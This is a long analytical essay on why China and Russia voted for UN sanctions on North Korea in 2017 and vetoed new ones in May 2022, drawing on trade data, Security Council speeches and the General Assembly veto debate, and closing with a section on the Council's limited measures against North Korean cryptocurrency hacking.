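A threat also loses force if the United States is likely to carry it out even if China accepts the resolution. China needed some reason to think that accepting would make unilateral action less likely, and the four no's and the reprieve for the banks each gave it one. China could also misjudge the threat. If it puts the probability of unilateral action at 30 per cent and vetoes, and the United States then acts, China loses 5 when it could have lost 2. Voeten found that doubt about whether a threat is credible can lead to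 unilateral action that all sides would rather have avoided.

The wish to control the text was part of the same calculation. A member willing to vote yes can ask for changes in return, and each change makes the resolution easier to accept. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that China and Russia did this together in September, and Nebenzia said in August that Russia's insistence had produced the humanitarian exemptions in resolution 2371. But this bargaining explains what the resolutions contained better than why they passed. A government that only wanted to limit the damage could have vetoed them, unless it expected a veto to lead to something worse.

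The model has two weaknesses. Nobody has measured these downsides, so it is easy to choose numbers after a vote that make the vote look sensible. The model also explains only why China would let a resolution pass, not why it voted yes instead of abstaining. A yes vote probably also served Beijing by giving Washington the public support it had bargained for (Haley thanked the Chinese delegation by name in August) and by signaling to Kim that he could not count on China to protect him from the consequences of further tests.

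### Did China enforce what it voted for?

A government gives up little by voting for sanctions if it controls the border and can let the trucks through. DeThomas saw some room for this in resolution 2375. He wrote for 38 North that the cap on crude oil shipments to North Korea was "really on the honor system" because countries did not have to report them. Chang went further and argued that China claimed to enforce the Council's resolutions but was not enforcing them at all. His article appeared in a spring/summer 2017 issue, so it could only have concerned the earlier sanctions. His claim was a poor forecast of China's enforcement of the new ones, at least for the first year.

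In November 2017, the second full month after the August bans took effect, China imported no coal, iron ore or lead from North Korea, according to the South China Morning Post. For 2018 as a whole, Reuters' *China's trade with North Korea falls 51 percent in 2018* (2019) and Agence France-Presse used Chinese customs totals, and the economist William Brown used more detailed Chinese trade statistics in *UN Sanctions Continue to Devastate North Korean Trade*. The South China Morning Post also reported an estimate for that year by South Korea's trade promotion agency.

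| Source | China's imports from North Korea, 2018 | China's exports to North Korea, 2018 | Total trade, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | $213 million (down 87.7%) | $2.22 billion (down 31.7%) | $2.43 billion (down 51.2%) |
| Agence France-Presse | $210 million (down 88%) | $2.18 billion (down 33.3%) | down 52.4% |
| Brown | $195 million (down 88%) | $2.01 billion (down 34%) | about $2.2 billion |
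| South Korean agency | | | $2.7 billion (down 48.2%) |

The percentages in the Agence France-Presse row come from figures in yuan, which explains some of the small differences. Crude oil, which China leaves out of its published figures, may explain part of the higher South Korean total. Brown estimated these shipments at about 600,000 tons a year, worth about $200 million. If that tonnage is right, China was supplying more than the 525,000 tons that resolution 2397 allowed from all countries combined.

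The Reuters percentages imply that China bought about $1.7 billion of North Korean goods in 2017 and only about $0.2 billion in 2018. Brown found that China's exports of electrical machinery to the North fell from $338 million to $7.7 million, and those of computers and similar equipment from $38 million to $472,000. North Korea usually bought about 6,000 trucks and 2,500 cars a year from China, but in 2018 it got 20 trucks and 46 cars. Chinese sales of food, tobacco and drink held up or grew. The 2017 resolutions allowed such trade, and one would also expect it from a government that was willing to squeeze North Korean industry but did not want hungry people on its border.

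These figures come from China and don't capture smuggling, though Brown thought that smuggling could replace only a small part of normal trade, and at a higher cost. China also stopped publishing its trade by product for much of 2018. NK News' *China continued imports of sanctioned iron, steel from North Korea in 2018* reported that data released later showed China had still bought some banned iron, steel, stone and textiles and traded in banned machinery, though in much smaller amounts than before. Even with these gaps, a fall of almost 90 per cent in recorded imports is hard to reconcile with the idea that China voted yes because it never meant to comply.

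In August 2017 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China would pay the most for the sanctions because it was North Korea's closest trading partner, and China called this a "price worth paying", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Backing of UN Sanctions May Not Push Pyongyang Back Into Talks*. Wang was probably right in absolute terms. Trade between the two countries fell by about $2.5 billion in 2018, and no other country had nearly as much to lose, since China accounted for a record 95.8 per cent of North Korea's foreign trade that year, by the South Korean agency's count. But $2.5 billion is a very small sum for an economy the size of China's. The risk of instability next door, which customs data don't measure, probably mattered more to China.

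China could manage that risk by varying how strictly it enforced the sanctions. In *China's Sanctions Enforcement and Fuel Prices in North Korea*, Benjamin Katzeff Silberstein found that enforcement was relatively stringent during the American "maximum pressure" campaign, but not uniform. Over about 18 months, fuel supplies to North Korea rose and fell in ways that seemed to follow China's security priorities more than any lasting commitment to the sanctions. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *The North Korean Economy and U.S. Policy* (2019) dates China's first serious enforcement to the same campaign, which is another reason to think that American pressure mattered.

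Signs of evasion appeared fairly soon. By August 2018 Russia and China were bringing back thousands of North Korean workers, according to One Free Korea's *The Myth of Maximum Pressure* (2018), a blog post arguing for tougher American measures. Wan Mahadi, Tan and Govindasamy, who studied 2017 to 2020, list selective compliance by China and Russia among the reasons the sanctions failed to make North Korea disarm.

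Chang (2025) describes a later decline in enforcement. He holds that China interferes with the enforcement of sanctions in the seas around it, that its policies have made Hong Kong a major hub for illicit activity, and that it did its best to disrupt the Panel of Experts. He also speculates that Beijing may have masterminded North Korea's arms sales to Russia and its dispatch of soldiers to the war in Ukraine, which is a reason for some caution about his reading of Chinese motives. Still, the decline he describes is consistent with the other sources' findings.

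China did not ignore the resolutions, but its votes committed it to less than the texts suggest because it could ease enforcement later without asking anyone. A government that knows this can accept a harsher resolution than it would if it had to enforce every paragraph indefinitely.

### Russia's votes and Russia's words

Explaining Russia's vote for the August resolution, Nebenzia accepted that North Korea's weapons programmes had to stop and said that missiles launched without warning endangered ships and aircraft. But he objected to using sanctions for the "economic asphyxiation" of the country, and he regretted that other members had not supported a paragraph proposed by Russia. He did not read the paragraph out, but it probably concerned the use of force, because he immediately went on to warn against military misadventures. With the adoption of this resolution, he said, "the pressure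 of sanctions has been exhausted", according to the UN Security Council record.

A month later, on 5 September, Putin was blunter. He called sanctions of any kind "useless and ineffective" against North Korea, and said its people would "eat grass" rather than give up the programme unless they felt safe. He pointed out that the United States had just put Russia on the same sanctions list as North Korea and Iran and was now asking for Russia's help, but he said Russia was willing to discuss details, the Kremlin transcript shows. The next day, in Vladivostok, he said that sanctions and pressure alone could not resolve the crisis, according to Reuters' *Putin* (2017). Russia nevertheless voted for more sanctions on 11 September and 22 December.

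Russia voted for sanctions partly because it had little trade to lose. Gabuev reports that its official trade with North Korea was worth $83.2 million in 2015, and that even an unofficial estimate including trade through third countries was only about $1 billion. Putin said that Russia sold the North 40,000 tonnes of oil and petrochemicals a quarter, which would be about 0.04 per cent of the more than 400 million tonnes it exported. The amount was not trivial for North Korea. At seven or eight barrels to the tonne, 160,000 tonnes a year is well over a million barrels, more than twice the December cap on refined products from all suppliers. Some of what Putin counted would have fallen outside that cap, but the December resolution still required Russia to give up some trade.

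Russia had more to lose on workers and on the port of Rajin. Putin said that the Russian Far East needed more workers, and Russian Railways had invested about $300 million in the line from the Russian border to Rajin, according to Gabuev. Russia voted yes after securing an exemption for Rajin and a longer deadline for sending North Korean workers home.

American threats against firms seem to have mattered less to Russia than to China, and none of the accounts of the Russian votes treats them as a main cause. Samore thought that Russia's vote "came easily" once the United States and China had agreed, and that Moscow was unlikely to go against a Chinese decision to support more sanctions. Baev, writing on the day of the September vote, predicted the same from Russia's past record. He added that Xi had not been telling Putin about his discussions with Trump, which would have left Russia reacting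 to a deal others had made.

From interviews with Russian officials and advisers, Gabuev identified four Russian interests: limiting tests and the spread of weapons technology, limiting the American military presence, prestige, and trade. New sanctions did not serve most of these interests, but he argues that Russia would accept them as long as it still looked like a critical player. Vetoing them alone, against China, would have put that image at risk. Russia also saw value in supporting anything that helped preserve an alternative to American force, as voting yes did. RUSI's *Does North Korea Matter to Russia?* describes forced regime change as Russia's worst fear.

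Gabuev also found that what Russian officials told the UN differed from what they believed. In public, Russia's goal was to rid the Korean peninsula of nuclear weapons. In private, officials and experts thought this impossible, because Kim had seen what happened to Iraq and Libya. They worried far more that North Korea might sell its technology to terrorists or dangerous states than that it would attack Russia. Yet Nebenzia played down this danger at the Council in August. He said North Korea was not supplying the components of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors, and objected to the text's reference to resolution 1540, which is meant to keep such weapons from them.

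Outside forecasters could misjudge Russia's votes by taking its objections to sanctions literally. Oxford Analytica's *Russia will defer to China's policy on North Korea* predicted that Moscow would support the existing sanctions but try to block their expansion. It was right about deference to China, but Russia then voted for three expansions in five months. Because there were only three votes and the two countries agreed each time, it is hard to prove that Russia was following China rather than reaching the same conclusion separately. Russia's complaints about individual paragraphs were still a better guide to what it would do than its criticism of sanctions in general, since a government can think a measure useless and have no strong reason to stop it. Putin's news conference suggested that Russia would veto the September resolution, while China's statement two days later that the UN should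 do more correctly suggested that both countries would support it.

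## Why did China and Russia veto new sanctions in May 2022?

On 26 May 2022 the United States asked the Council to cut North Korea's oil caps by a quarter and add smaller penalties. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia voted against. The two countries had been moving away from the 2017 policy for years. They first proposed lifting sanctions in late 2019, and by late 2021 they were blocking even statements about missile tests. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rivalry between China and the United States made agreement harder, but the shift began well before the invasion. The main reason for the vetoes was probably that Washington no longer had much to threaten the two countries with if they refused.

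### From a testing pause to proposals for relief

North Korea stopped testing nuclear devices after September 2017 and intercontinental missiles after that November. In April 2018 it declared a moratorium on both, and it then closed and partly dismantled its nuclear test site at Punggye-ri. Trump and Kim met in Singapore in June 2018 and agreed in general terms to improve relations, build a lasting peace and work towards denuclearization. They did not settle who would do what, or when, and their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, broke down over those questions. The Korea Economic Institute's *The Failed UN Security Council Resolution on North Korea* says the North offered vaguely defined concessions there on Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, in exchange for substantial relief from multilateral sanctions.

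China and Russia mostly shared North Korea's view of how sanctions relief should be exchanged for denuclearization. *North Korea, China, Russia Converge Positions* (Masterson, 2020) reports that the three governments held their own talks from 2018. After a meeting that October, China's foreign ministry said it was time to start considering adjusting the UN sanctions. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, later called the shared approach "action-by-action, step-by-step", with some sanctions lifted each time North Korea took a step. The Trump administration had long held that full denuclearization must come first, but in December 2019 its UN ambassador, Kelly Craft, told the Council that Washington could act in parallel and be flexible.

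On 16 December 2019 China and Russia circulated a draft resolution to lift the bans on North Korean exports of statues, seafood and textiles. It would also have let North Koreans keep working abroad, though the deadline for sending them home was six days away, and exempted rail and road projects between the two Koreas from sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *China And Russia Propose Lifting Some UN Sanctions on N. Korea* (2019). The offer was large, since seafood and textiles together made up, by 2017 estimates, roughly half of the exports that the Council banned that year. According to an Agence France-Presse report carried by SpaceWar, the draft did not specify what North Korea would have to do in return.

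Two weeks later, The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the United States, Britain and France had said it was the wrong time to consider lifting sanctions. China and Russia never put the draft to a vote. An American veto would have defeated it, but it also lacked support among the other members, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022), a forecast of the Council's work in May 2022. The day after the draft appeared, Smith (2019) wrote in *U.S.-led pressure fractures as China, Russia push for North Korea sanctions relief* that it signalled the likely end of united pressure on Pyongyang, which proved largely right.

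China and Russia tried again on 29 October 2021 with a longer draft, which would also have removed the cap on refined petroleum, according to a Reuters story in Inquirer's *China, Russia revive push to lift UN sanctions on North Korea* (2021). The draft's opening paragraphs credited North Korea with the moratorium on nuclear and long-range missile tests. Davenport (2021), in *China, Russia Propose North Korea Sanctions Relief*, points out that the draft didn't mention that the Council had banned all of North Korea's ballistic missile launches, including the shorter-range ones it was still carrying out, or that satellite images suggested it was still producing material for bombs. The US Mission replied that North Korea had taken no steps to comply with the Council's demands. Diplomats told the Associated Press that the draft would be as hard to pass as the first one, according to The Diplomat's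 *China Russia urge UNSC to end key sanctions on North Korea* (2021).

By then the two countries were also blocking criticism. On 1 October 2021 they opposed France's proposed joint statement on recent missile tests. A meeting on 20 October, the day after North Korea tested a submarine-launched missile, also ended without a statement. *US should show more 'flexibility' in handling North Korea* (The Vibes, 2022) reported that on 4 February 2022 eight of the 15 members, including China and Russia, declined to sign a statement drafted by the United States. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the United States should come up with more attractive and flexible proposals.

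Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. A month later, on 24 March, North Korea carried out its first full test of an intercontinental missile since 2017. Pyongyang said it was the new Hwasong-17, while South Korea's defence ministry thought it was the smaller, older Hwasong-15. Either was enough to trigger the 2397 commitment, the Council's promise in paragraph 28 of resolution 2397 to restrict fuel further. The launch also ended the moratorium on which China and Russia had based their case for relief, but they kept promoting the relief draft.

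### From the 12 April draft to the vote

At an open meeting on 25 March, the United States said it would propose a new sanctions resolution. It also suggested a short text for the press urging North Korea to comply with the Council's resolutions and return to talks, but China and Russia apparently opposed the text. Washington then discussed its sanctions draft with China, as it usually had before 2022. After more than two weeks, it gave the draft to the whole Council on 12 April.

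At the first round of negotiations, on 14 April, China and Russia said they did not support the draft. They argued that more sanctions would not calm the peninsula and would hurt ordinary North Koreans. They offered instead to support a presidential statement, which could not impose sanctions. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022), published the day after the vote, says they repeated this position in later rounds and did not otherwise engage with the text. Neither country seems to have circulated a draft statement, indicated what one would contain, or attended the last round.

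The other members did negotiate. The first American draft would have cut the oil caps by 50 per cent. Some members objected that North Korea was already allowed less oil than it needed, so a deep cut might punish the population without slowing the weapons programmes. The United States then reduced the proposed cut to 25 per cent.

| Million barrels a year | Cap since 2017 | First draft (50% cut) | Final draft (25% cut) |
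|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Refined products | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 |

In 2017, the United States dropped its proposed oil embargo to avoid a double veto by China and Russia. In 2022, China and Russia made no counter-offer on the text, so the United States made concessions to members without a veto. These concessions increased the majority for the resolution, but it was still going to fail.

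The draft would have cut refined products by 125,000 barrels a year, far less than the roughly four million that the Council removed in 2017. The proposed cut to crude mattered more, at least on paper, because the Council had never before forced China to send less. Published estimates from 2017 and 2018 put China's deliveries at 500,000 to 600,000 tons a year. The draft allowed 393,750 tons a year from all countries combined, so if deliveries were still near those levels, China would have had to reduce them by between a fifth and a third.

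Most of the draft dealt with matters other than oil. It would have banned sales of tobacco to North Korea and purchases of its clocks, watches and mineral fuels. It would have extended the ban on ballistic missile launches to cruise missiles and anything else that could deliver a nuclear weapon. It would also have added five tankers, a trade representative in Vietnam, a company that sent workers abroad and an arms dealer to the sanctions lists, and introduced some measures against hacking. The ban on mineral fuels may have been more awkward for Russia than it looked. Coal counts as a mineral fuel in the customs code, and the ban covered fuel bought from North Korea "whether or not originating" there, with no exception for Russian coal shipped through Rajin, which the Council had protected in August 2017. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, did not mention this when he explained his vote,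 so it probably did not decide the vote.

The draft would also have loosened some rules on aid. The 1718 Committee would have had ten months to list the types of goods that aid groups could send after simply notifying it. It could also have exempted UN pandemic relief as a package, instead of case by case. The list would have lapsed unless the committee renewed it every 180 days, and since the committee decides by consensus, any one member could have ended it by refusing. The draft still offered aid groups more than they had, and Norway, which chaired the committee, thought it would have broadened the exemptions considerably.

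On 25 May North Korea fired three ballistic missiles, one of them intercontinental. The United States finalized its fifth draft the next day, skipping the usual waiting period in which members can object, and the Council voted that afternoon. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, chaired the meeting because the United States held the Council's presidency for May. She told members that the text had been circulating for nine weeks, which is right only if counted from late March, when the talks with China began. The full Council had had it for a little over six weeks.

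### What each side told the Council

Explaining his vote, Zhang Jun blamed the United States for the return of tension, according to the meeting record attached to the UN Security Council's special report. He said North Korea had taken steps in 2018 to disarm and calm the situation, but Washington had not reciprocated. He called sanctions a means, not an end. The Council had adopted ten resolutions imposing them, and he thought it should have put as much effort into talks and eased the measures where appropriate. He said cutting fuel by a quarter would do nothing to solve the nuclear problem and would "sever a lifeline" for ordinary people during a COVID-19 outbreak. He thought it contradictory to offer humanitarian help while pressing for more sanctions.

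In much of the rest of his speech, he criticized American policy in Asia, including US cooperation on nuclear submarines, cruise missile sales, hypersonic weapons, military exercises and alliances. In his last intervention, he said the real question was whether anyone wanted to use Korea as "a chess piece on the chessboard" of an Indo-Pacific strategy. He added that China would take "stern and firm action" if other countries were planning to spread war to north-east Asia.

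Nebenzia called further pressure "mistaken, ineffective and inhumane". He said the sanctions of 2016 and 2017 had mainly hurt ordinary people, and that medicines were already seriously scarce before the pandemic. Like Zhang, he said North Korea's conciliatory steps in 2018 and 2019 had gone unanswered. He also cited AUKUS, the new security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, as a reason for Pyongyang to doubt American intentions.

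Thomas-Greenfield said the only thing that had changed since 2017 was that two permanent members refused to do their job. She argued that North Korea was still a threat, the Council still had its mandate, the humanitarian situation had been dire before, and Washington was still willing to talk without preconditions. She counted 23 ballistic missile launches since January, six of them intercontinental. Security Council Report counted only two intercontinental tests by then, on 24 March and 25 May. The American count probably includes failed launches and tests of parts of the missile system.

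She also said that North Korea had suspended such tests for five years after the Council's 2017 commitment. The pause lasted about four years and four months, and its cause is hard to know. The threat of losing more oil may have helped, and so may the summits or the fact that Kim had already shown that his missiles had the range to threaten the United States. China attributed the pause to North Korea's goodwill, and neither side had evidence that could rule out the other's explanation.

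Several members that voted yes also had doubts about sanctions, but evidently still thought that an intercontinental missile called for some response. Kenya's ambassador regretted long-running sanctions and asked for a review of them. Brazil's ambassador shared the concerns about sanctions' effect on civilians and whether they change states' behaviour, but said that the Council could not ignore violations of its own decisions. Mexico and Gabon also voted yes, although two months earlier Mexico had told the Council that the sanctions were clearly not working and Gabon had urged it to draw lessons from their failure.

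### Did the 2397 commitment require a resolution?

Members disagreed most sharply over what the Council had promised in December 2017. Thomas-Greenfield said before the vote, "Only through a resolution can we deliver on the commitment". Japan's ambassador made the same point afterwards, recalling that every permanent member had agreed to restrict oil further. Zhang replied that the Council should decide together what action to take, and that it was "not dictated by a single member". Nebenzia did not address the commitment.

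Zhang had a fair point about the details. Paragraph 28 gives no amount or date, so it did not require a 25 per cent cut or a vote in May. The United States' draft also covered much more than the paragraph does. China could have accepted the whole commitment and still opposed the tobacco ban or the new names on the lists.

But the action promised in the paragraph concerns petroleum, and a presidential statement can't restrict anyone's oil sales. Seven months earlier, China and Russia had also circulated a draft that would have abolished the cap on refined products. It is much harder to argue that a statement would have fulfilled the Council's commitment than that circumstances had changed and the Council should drop it. Zhang did not explain how a statement could fulfill it.

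He had a better argument from another part of the same resolutions, which he described as "an integral whole". In its resolutions on North Korea, the Council customarily says it is ready to strengthen, modify, suspend or lift the sanctions depending on how far the country complies. China held that the Council had ignored the second half of this formula while North Korea was holding back from tests. The United States answered that pausing some tests was not compliance, since the Council had ordered the North to give up its weapons. The Americans were right about the text. But China's view was not unreasonable as a description of how two governments might bargain their way towards disarmament, because a country that gets nothing for a partial step has less reason to take the next one.

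The commitment was addressed to the Council as a body. Zhang insisted that China was entitled to vote for, vote against or abstain, and no one at the meeting proposed a legal remedy. Thomas-Greenfield spoke instead of "the worthlessness of their word". The American drafters may have drawn a lesson from this, since their text cites paragraph 28 as the basis for the oil cuts, but its own warning about the next test uses the older formula of "further significant measures" and does not mention petroleum.

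The two sides also disagreed about whether a presidential statement had ever been a real alternative. Zhang said that most members wanted one and that only the United States was blocking it. Thomas-Greenfield said that she had never seen a draft, and that when her team pressed China on the contents, it would accept only an update to the list of banned weapons technology, which earlier resolutions already allowed. Security Council Report's account supports her on the missing draft. China and Russia had also blocked a weaker press text in March, so it is doubtful that they would have agreed to a strong statement in May. But the United States, as the penholder, could have tested their offer by writing a statement itself, and it kept to the resolution instead.

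### Answering to the General Assembly

Until April 2022, a permanent member could veto a draft resolution without having to defend its vote outside the Council. On 26 April the General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, adopted a rule requiring it to debate every veto within ten working days. Liechtenstein proposed the rule, and 83 states co-sponsored it, including Britain, France and the United States, according to the United Nations. DW's *In landmark UN meeting, China and Russia defend veto* (2022) traces the rule to frustration with Russia's vetoes over Ukraine. The veto of the North Korea sanctions was the first to be debated under it.

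At the debate on 8 June, Zhang repeated that the "flip-flop" of American policy had caused the crisis. He was more specific than he had been in the Council, saying that Washington should ease sanctions in certain areas and end joint military exercises with South Korea. Russia's deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, said it was futile to expect North Korea to disarm unconditionally under a spiral of sanctions.

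Jeffrey DeLaurentis of the United States brought up the partnership with "no limits" that China and Russia had declared three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. "We hope these vetoes are not a reflection of that partnership," he said, and he called the two countries' explanations "insufficient, not credible and not convincing". Wu Jianjian, a Chinese diplomat, later rejected his remarks as presumptuous and said that more sanctions would only make a political solution more remote. According to BusinessWorld, DeLaurentis also said that Washington was "more than prepared" to discuss easing sanctions to achieve denuclearization. So the United States and China were both willing in principle to ease sanctions in exchange for disarmament, but they still disagreed about who should move first, as the United States and North Korea had in Hanoi.

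North Korea's ambassador, Kim Song, also spoke, claiming a right to self-defence and asking why the Council never condemned American missile tests. South Korea's representative disputed the argument that silence would encourage restraint, noting that the North had fired eight missiles in one day the previous weekend. The Korea Times (2022) called that an apparent record. Dozens of other states took part, and the United Nations summary *General Assembly Holds Landmark Debate on Security Council's Veto of Draft Text* suggests that most who mentioned the vetoes regretted them, though Syria defended them. The Assembly can't overturn a veto, and neither China nor Russia changed its position. They did have to explain themselves to governments that mostly disagreed with them, which was a penalty, though probably a light one.

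### Which explanation fits?

Doubts about sanctions made the veto easier for China and Russia to defend, but did not make it necessary. Russia voted for sanctions twice in late 2017, after Putin had called them useless. China's doubts may have grown after 2017, since North Korea lost most of its legal exports but kept its weapons. Yet Mexico, Gabon, Brazil and Kenya had similar doubts and still voted for the new sanctions in 2022.

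China and Russia rejected the draft in mid-April 2022, before North Korea first acknowledged a COVID-19 outbreak in May, so humanitarian concern about the outbreak does not explain their initial opposition. Their concern for civilians predated the outbreak and may have been sincere. North Korea had sealed its borders in 2020, food and medicine were short, and other Council members were worried enough about the proposed fuel cut to get it halved. But China and Russia apparently asked for neither a smaller cut nor wider exemptions, and in 2017 they had accepted a far deeper cut in refined fuel.

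China's rivalry with the United States explains more. It would explain why Zhang spent so much time on submarines and alliances, and why he suspected that Washington was using Korea against China. Relations had become much worse since 2017, and a Chinese government that expects a long contest with the United States has less reason to help it weaken a neighbour that keeps American troops at a distance. But the rivalry already existed in August 2017, when Liu Jieyi, then China's ambassador, complained at length about the THAAD missile defence system at the same meeting where China voted for sanctions. Something must have outweighed the rivalry in 2017 but not in 2022.

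China and Russia's position began to change before the war in Ukraine. The first draft resolution to relieve sanctions was more than two years old when Russia invaded, and both countries had been refusing to join statements on missile tests since at least October 2021. Some cooperation on North Korea also continued after the invasion. In late March 2022, a month into the war, the Council renewed the Panel of Experts for another year. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022), written on the eve of the renewal, the United States had again cleared the text with the other permanent members first, and only the dates and document numbers had changed since the previous year. China and Russia were apparently willing to keep the existing system going but not to add to it.

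The votes of other members also suggest that the veto was not a by-product of the war in Ukraine. India and the United Arab Emirates abstained in February when the Council voted on the invasion, but both supported the North Korea draft in May. The war could still have influenced Russia. Western governments had cut it off from much of their trade and finance, so it had little left to protect in its relations with Washington. That may explain why Russia was ready to veto in 2022, when in 2017 it had complained but voted yes. China and Russia voted the same way in both years, and outsiders cannot tell whether Russia would have vetoed alone.

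By 2022 the American outside option, meaning what the United States would do if the Council did not act, had become less threatening to both countries. In 2017 China had to consider possible penalties on its banks, new trade measures and some chance of a war on its border. By 2022 the United States had put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, so it had already carried out much of the economic threat. The Biden administration was offering North Korea talks without preconditions and was not threatening to attack. Its own sanctions that spring were small, penalizing two Russian companies and one North Korean entity on 24 March and five more entities tied to the weapons programmes on 1 April. After the vote Thomas-Greenfield promised to keep restricting those programmes together with willing countries, which the United States was already doing.

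A veto therefore exposed China and Russia to little beyond criticism. Accepting the resolution would have reduced China's freedom to supply crude oil, and both countries would have been helping Washington for nothing in return. The main point in favour of this explanation is that it also fits their yes votes in 2017, when refusing looked more dangerous. None of the officials who spoke in 2022 described the choice this way, though they would have had little reason to, so the explanation rests on how well it fits the sequence of events rather than on testimony. It also doesn't explain why China and Russia didn't abstain, let the resolution pass and then enforce it loosely, as they had done with parts of the earlier ones. Their public veto suggests that they also wanted to be seen refusing, and here the rivalry and the war probably did matter.

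### Why did Washington force the vote?

The United States had known since 14 April that the draft would probably fail. DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) quotes Jenny Town, director of 38 North, calling the decision to press ahead "a big mistake". She thought that any agreement between China, Russia and the United States would have sent Pyongyang a strong signal in that political climate, and that Washington had given up the chance of one by pursuing a text that was sure to fail. One European diplomat backed the resolution but would have waited for a nuclear test. The Manila Times' *China, Russia veto US bid at UN to punish NKorea* reported that other American allies quietly wondered whether to go ahead at all.

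Thomas-Greenfield thought a vote was needed because continued silence was dangerous. The Council had said it would respond to an intercontinental missile test, and by her count it had now let six pass without doing so. If it did nothing again, North Korea and other governments would learn that its commitments were empty. But a failed vote would show them this more publicly. Jeffrey Prescott, her deputy, wrote afterwards that North Korea would now feel freer to escalate. That result was foreseeable, since his own mission had expected to lose the vote.

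Other motives fit the US decision to call the vote better, although they are inferences. Under the new rule, China and Russia would have to defend a veto publicly in the General Assembly, and Thomas-Greenfield told them so twice at the meeting. The United States also held the Council presidency, which gave it a good deal of control over the calendar, but only until the end of May. The launch on 25 May, just after Biden had visited South Korea and Japan, gave Washington an occasion to call the vote in that last week. The result of 13 votes to 2 showed Seoul and Tokyo that Washington had tried, and could help it organize pressure outside the UN.

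The United States may also have been preparing for another attempt at sanctions. American officials expected a seventh nuclear test and said they would push for UN sanctions again if it took place. Western diplomats told reporters that a version of the failed text could come back. The text was already drafted and 13 members had supported it, so the Council could have acted quickly if a nuclear test had changed minds in Beijing and Moscow.

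Smith (2022), in *Analysis-Security Council split spells end of an era for U.S.-led sanctions*, wrote that the vetoes "shattered any veneer of global cooperation". "Veneer" is a fair word, since the Council had not agreed on a new sanctions resolution for more than four years. But until the vetoes, North Korea could only guess whether China and Russia would block a response to an intercontinental missile. The vote Washington called removed that doubt, which may have been one of the few restraints that the commitment in Resolution 2397 still provided.

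## Has the Council ever acted against North Korean hacking?

The draft resolution that China and Russia vetoed in May 2022 contained the only measures against North Korean hacking that the Council has voted on. No resolution in force contains similar measures. By the time of the vote, UN investigators had been warning for years that hackers were bringing North Korea the kind of money the Council had tried to cut off. The thefts have since become much larger.

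### What the Panel of Experts reported

The Panel of Experts tracked stolen cryptocurrency as well as ships and bank accounts. In 2021 it told the Council that North Korea had stolen about $316.4 million in virtual assets between 2019 and November 2020. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts*, that figure came from a single country, which the Panel did not name.

A year later the Panel described how the thefts worked. The attackers targeted organisations that kept cryptocurrency in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet. They got in through phishing messages, flaws in code, malware or "advanced social engineering" (deceiving employees into giving them access). They then moved the coins to addresses North Korea controlled and laundered them carefully before cashing out.

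In its final report, in March 2024, the Panel said it was investigating 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. That period includes the earlier one, so the two figures can't be added. Over seven years, $3 billion averages a little over $400 million a year. American estimates put the yearly cost of the 2017 export bans at about $2 billion, so hacking on that scale might have replaced a fifth of the lost income.

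These totals are rough. The Panel could not seize a server or question a suspect, so it depended heavily on what governments, victims and security firms told it.

### What the resolutions in force cover

None of the Council's sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2017 contains a measure aimed at hacking. The three major resolutions of 2017 do not mention the WannaCry ransomware attack of that May, which the United States publicly blamed on North Korea in December.

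Some of the Council's general sanctions apply to hackers. The Lazarus Group, probably the best known of North Korea's hacking groups, belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main intelligence agency. The bureau is on the UN sanctions list, so states must freeze its assets and those of any body it owns or controls. Resolution 2397 also required states to send home nearly all North Koreans earning income abroad, whether they were programmers or construction workers.

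These rules set out what other states must do about money and people, but none requires North Korea to stop hacking. The US government nevertheless treats the hacking itself as a breach. VOA's *Protecting the US from DPRK Cyber Crimes*, an editorial giving the government's view, says the country's cyber and IT activities "violate UN Security Council resolutions".

That argument is good where a company pays a listed body or the proceeds go into missiles, since the Council has banned both. It is weaker for the theft itself, because an exchange that is robbed hasn't chosen to finance anyone. The closest thing to a ban on theft is an older order to North Korea to refrain from "any other provocation". Those words follow a mention of missile launches and nuclear tests, so they are hard to apply to robbing an exchange. The American drafters repeated the order in 2022, but evidently thought that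 hacking needed its own paragraphs.

### The cyber parts of the 2022 draft

The draft, which the UN Security Council attached to its special report on the veto, dealt with hacking and IT work in four main places:

| Part of the draft | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 20 | States stop their people and companies from buying IT services from North Korea | Binding on all states |
| Paragraph 21 | States stop North Korean hackers from using their territory | A request to all states |
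| Paragraph 22 | North Korea stops breaking into UN computer systems | Binding on North Korea |
| Annex II | Asset freeze on the Lazarus Group | Binding on all states |

Paragraph 20 was a trade ban, placed straight after the ban on tobacco sales and outside the part of the text headed "Malicious Cyber Activity". It would have covered anyone who bought IT services from North Korea or helped someone else to do so. It made no exception for a company that did not know whom it was hiring, although North Korean programmers often hide who they are. Paragraph 25 would have supported it by making clear that the duty to send workers home applied to every North Korean earning income in a country, whatever visa they held. A government could not then have let a programmer stay because they had entered as a student.

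Paragraph 21 was softer. It expressed "deep concern" about North Korea's hacking of other countries and their banks, and called upon states to keep hackers from working on their territory. It suggested sending the hackers home and closing businesses associated with them. According to Security Council Report, the drafters amended the wording during negotiations to make clear that these were only examples. If North Korea's hackers abroad were living where most of its other overseas workers were, the request would have mattered most to China and Russia. The paragraph covered only hacking meant to evade sanctions and contribute to the nuclear and missile programmes, which kept it within the Council's existing case against North Korea.

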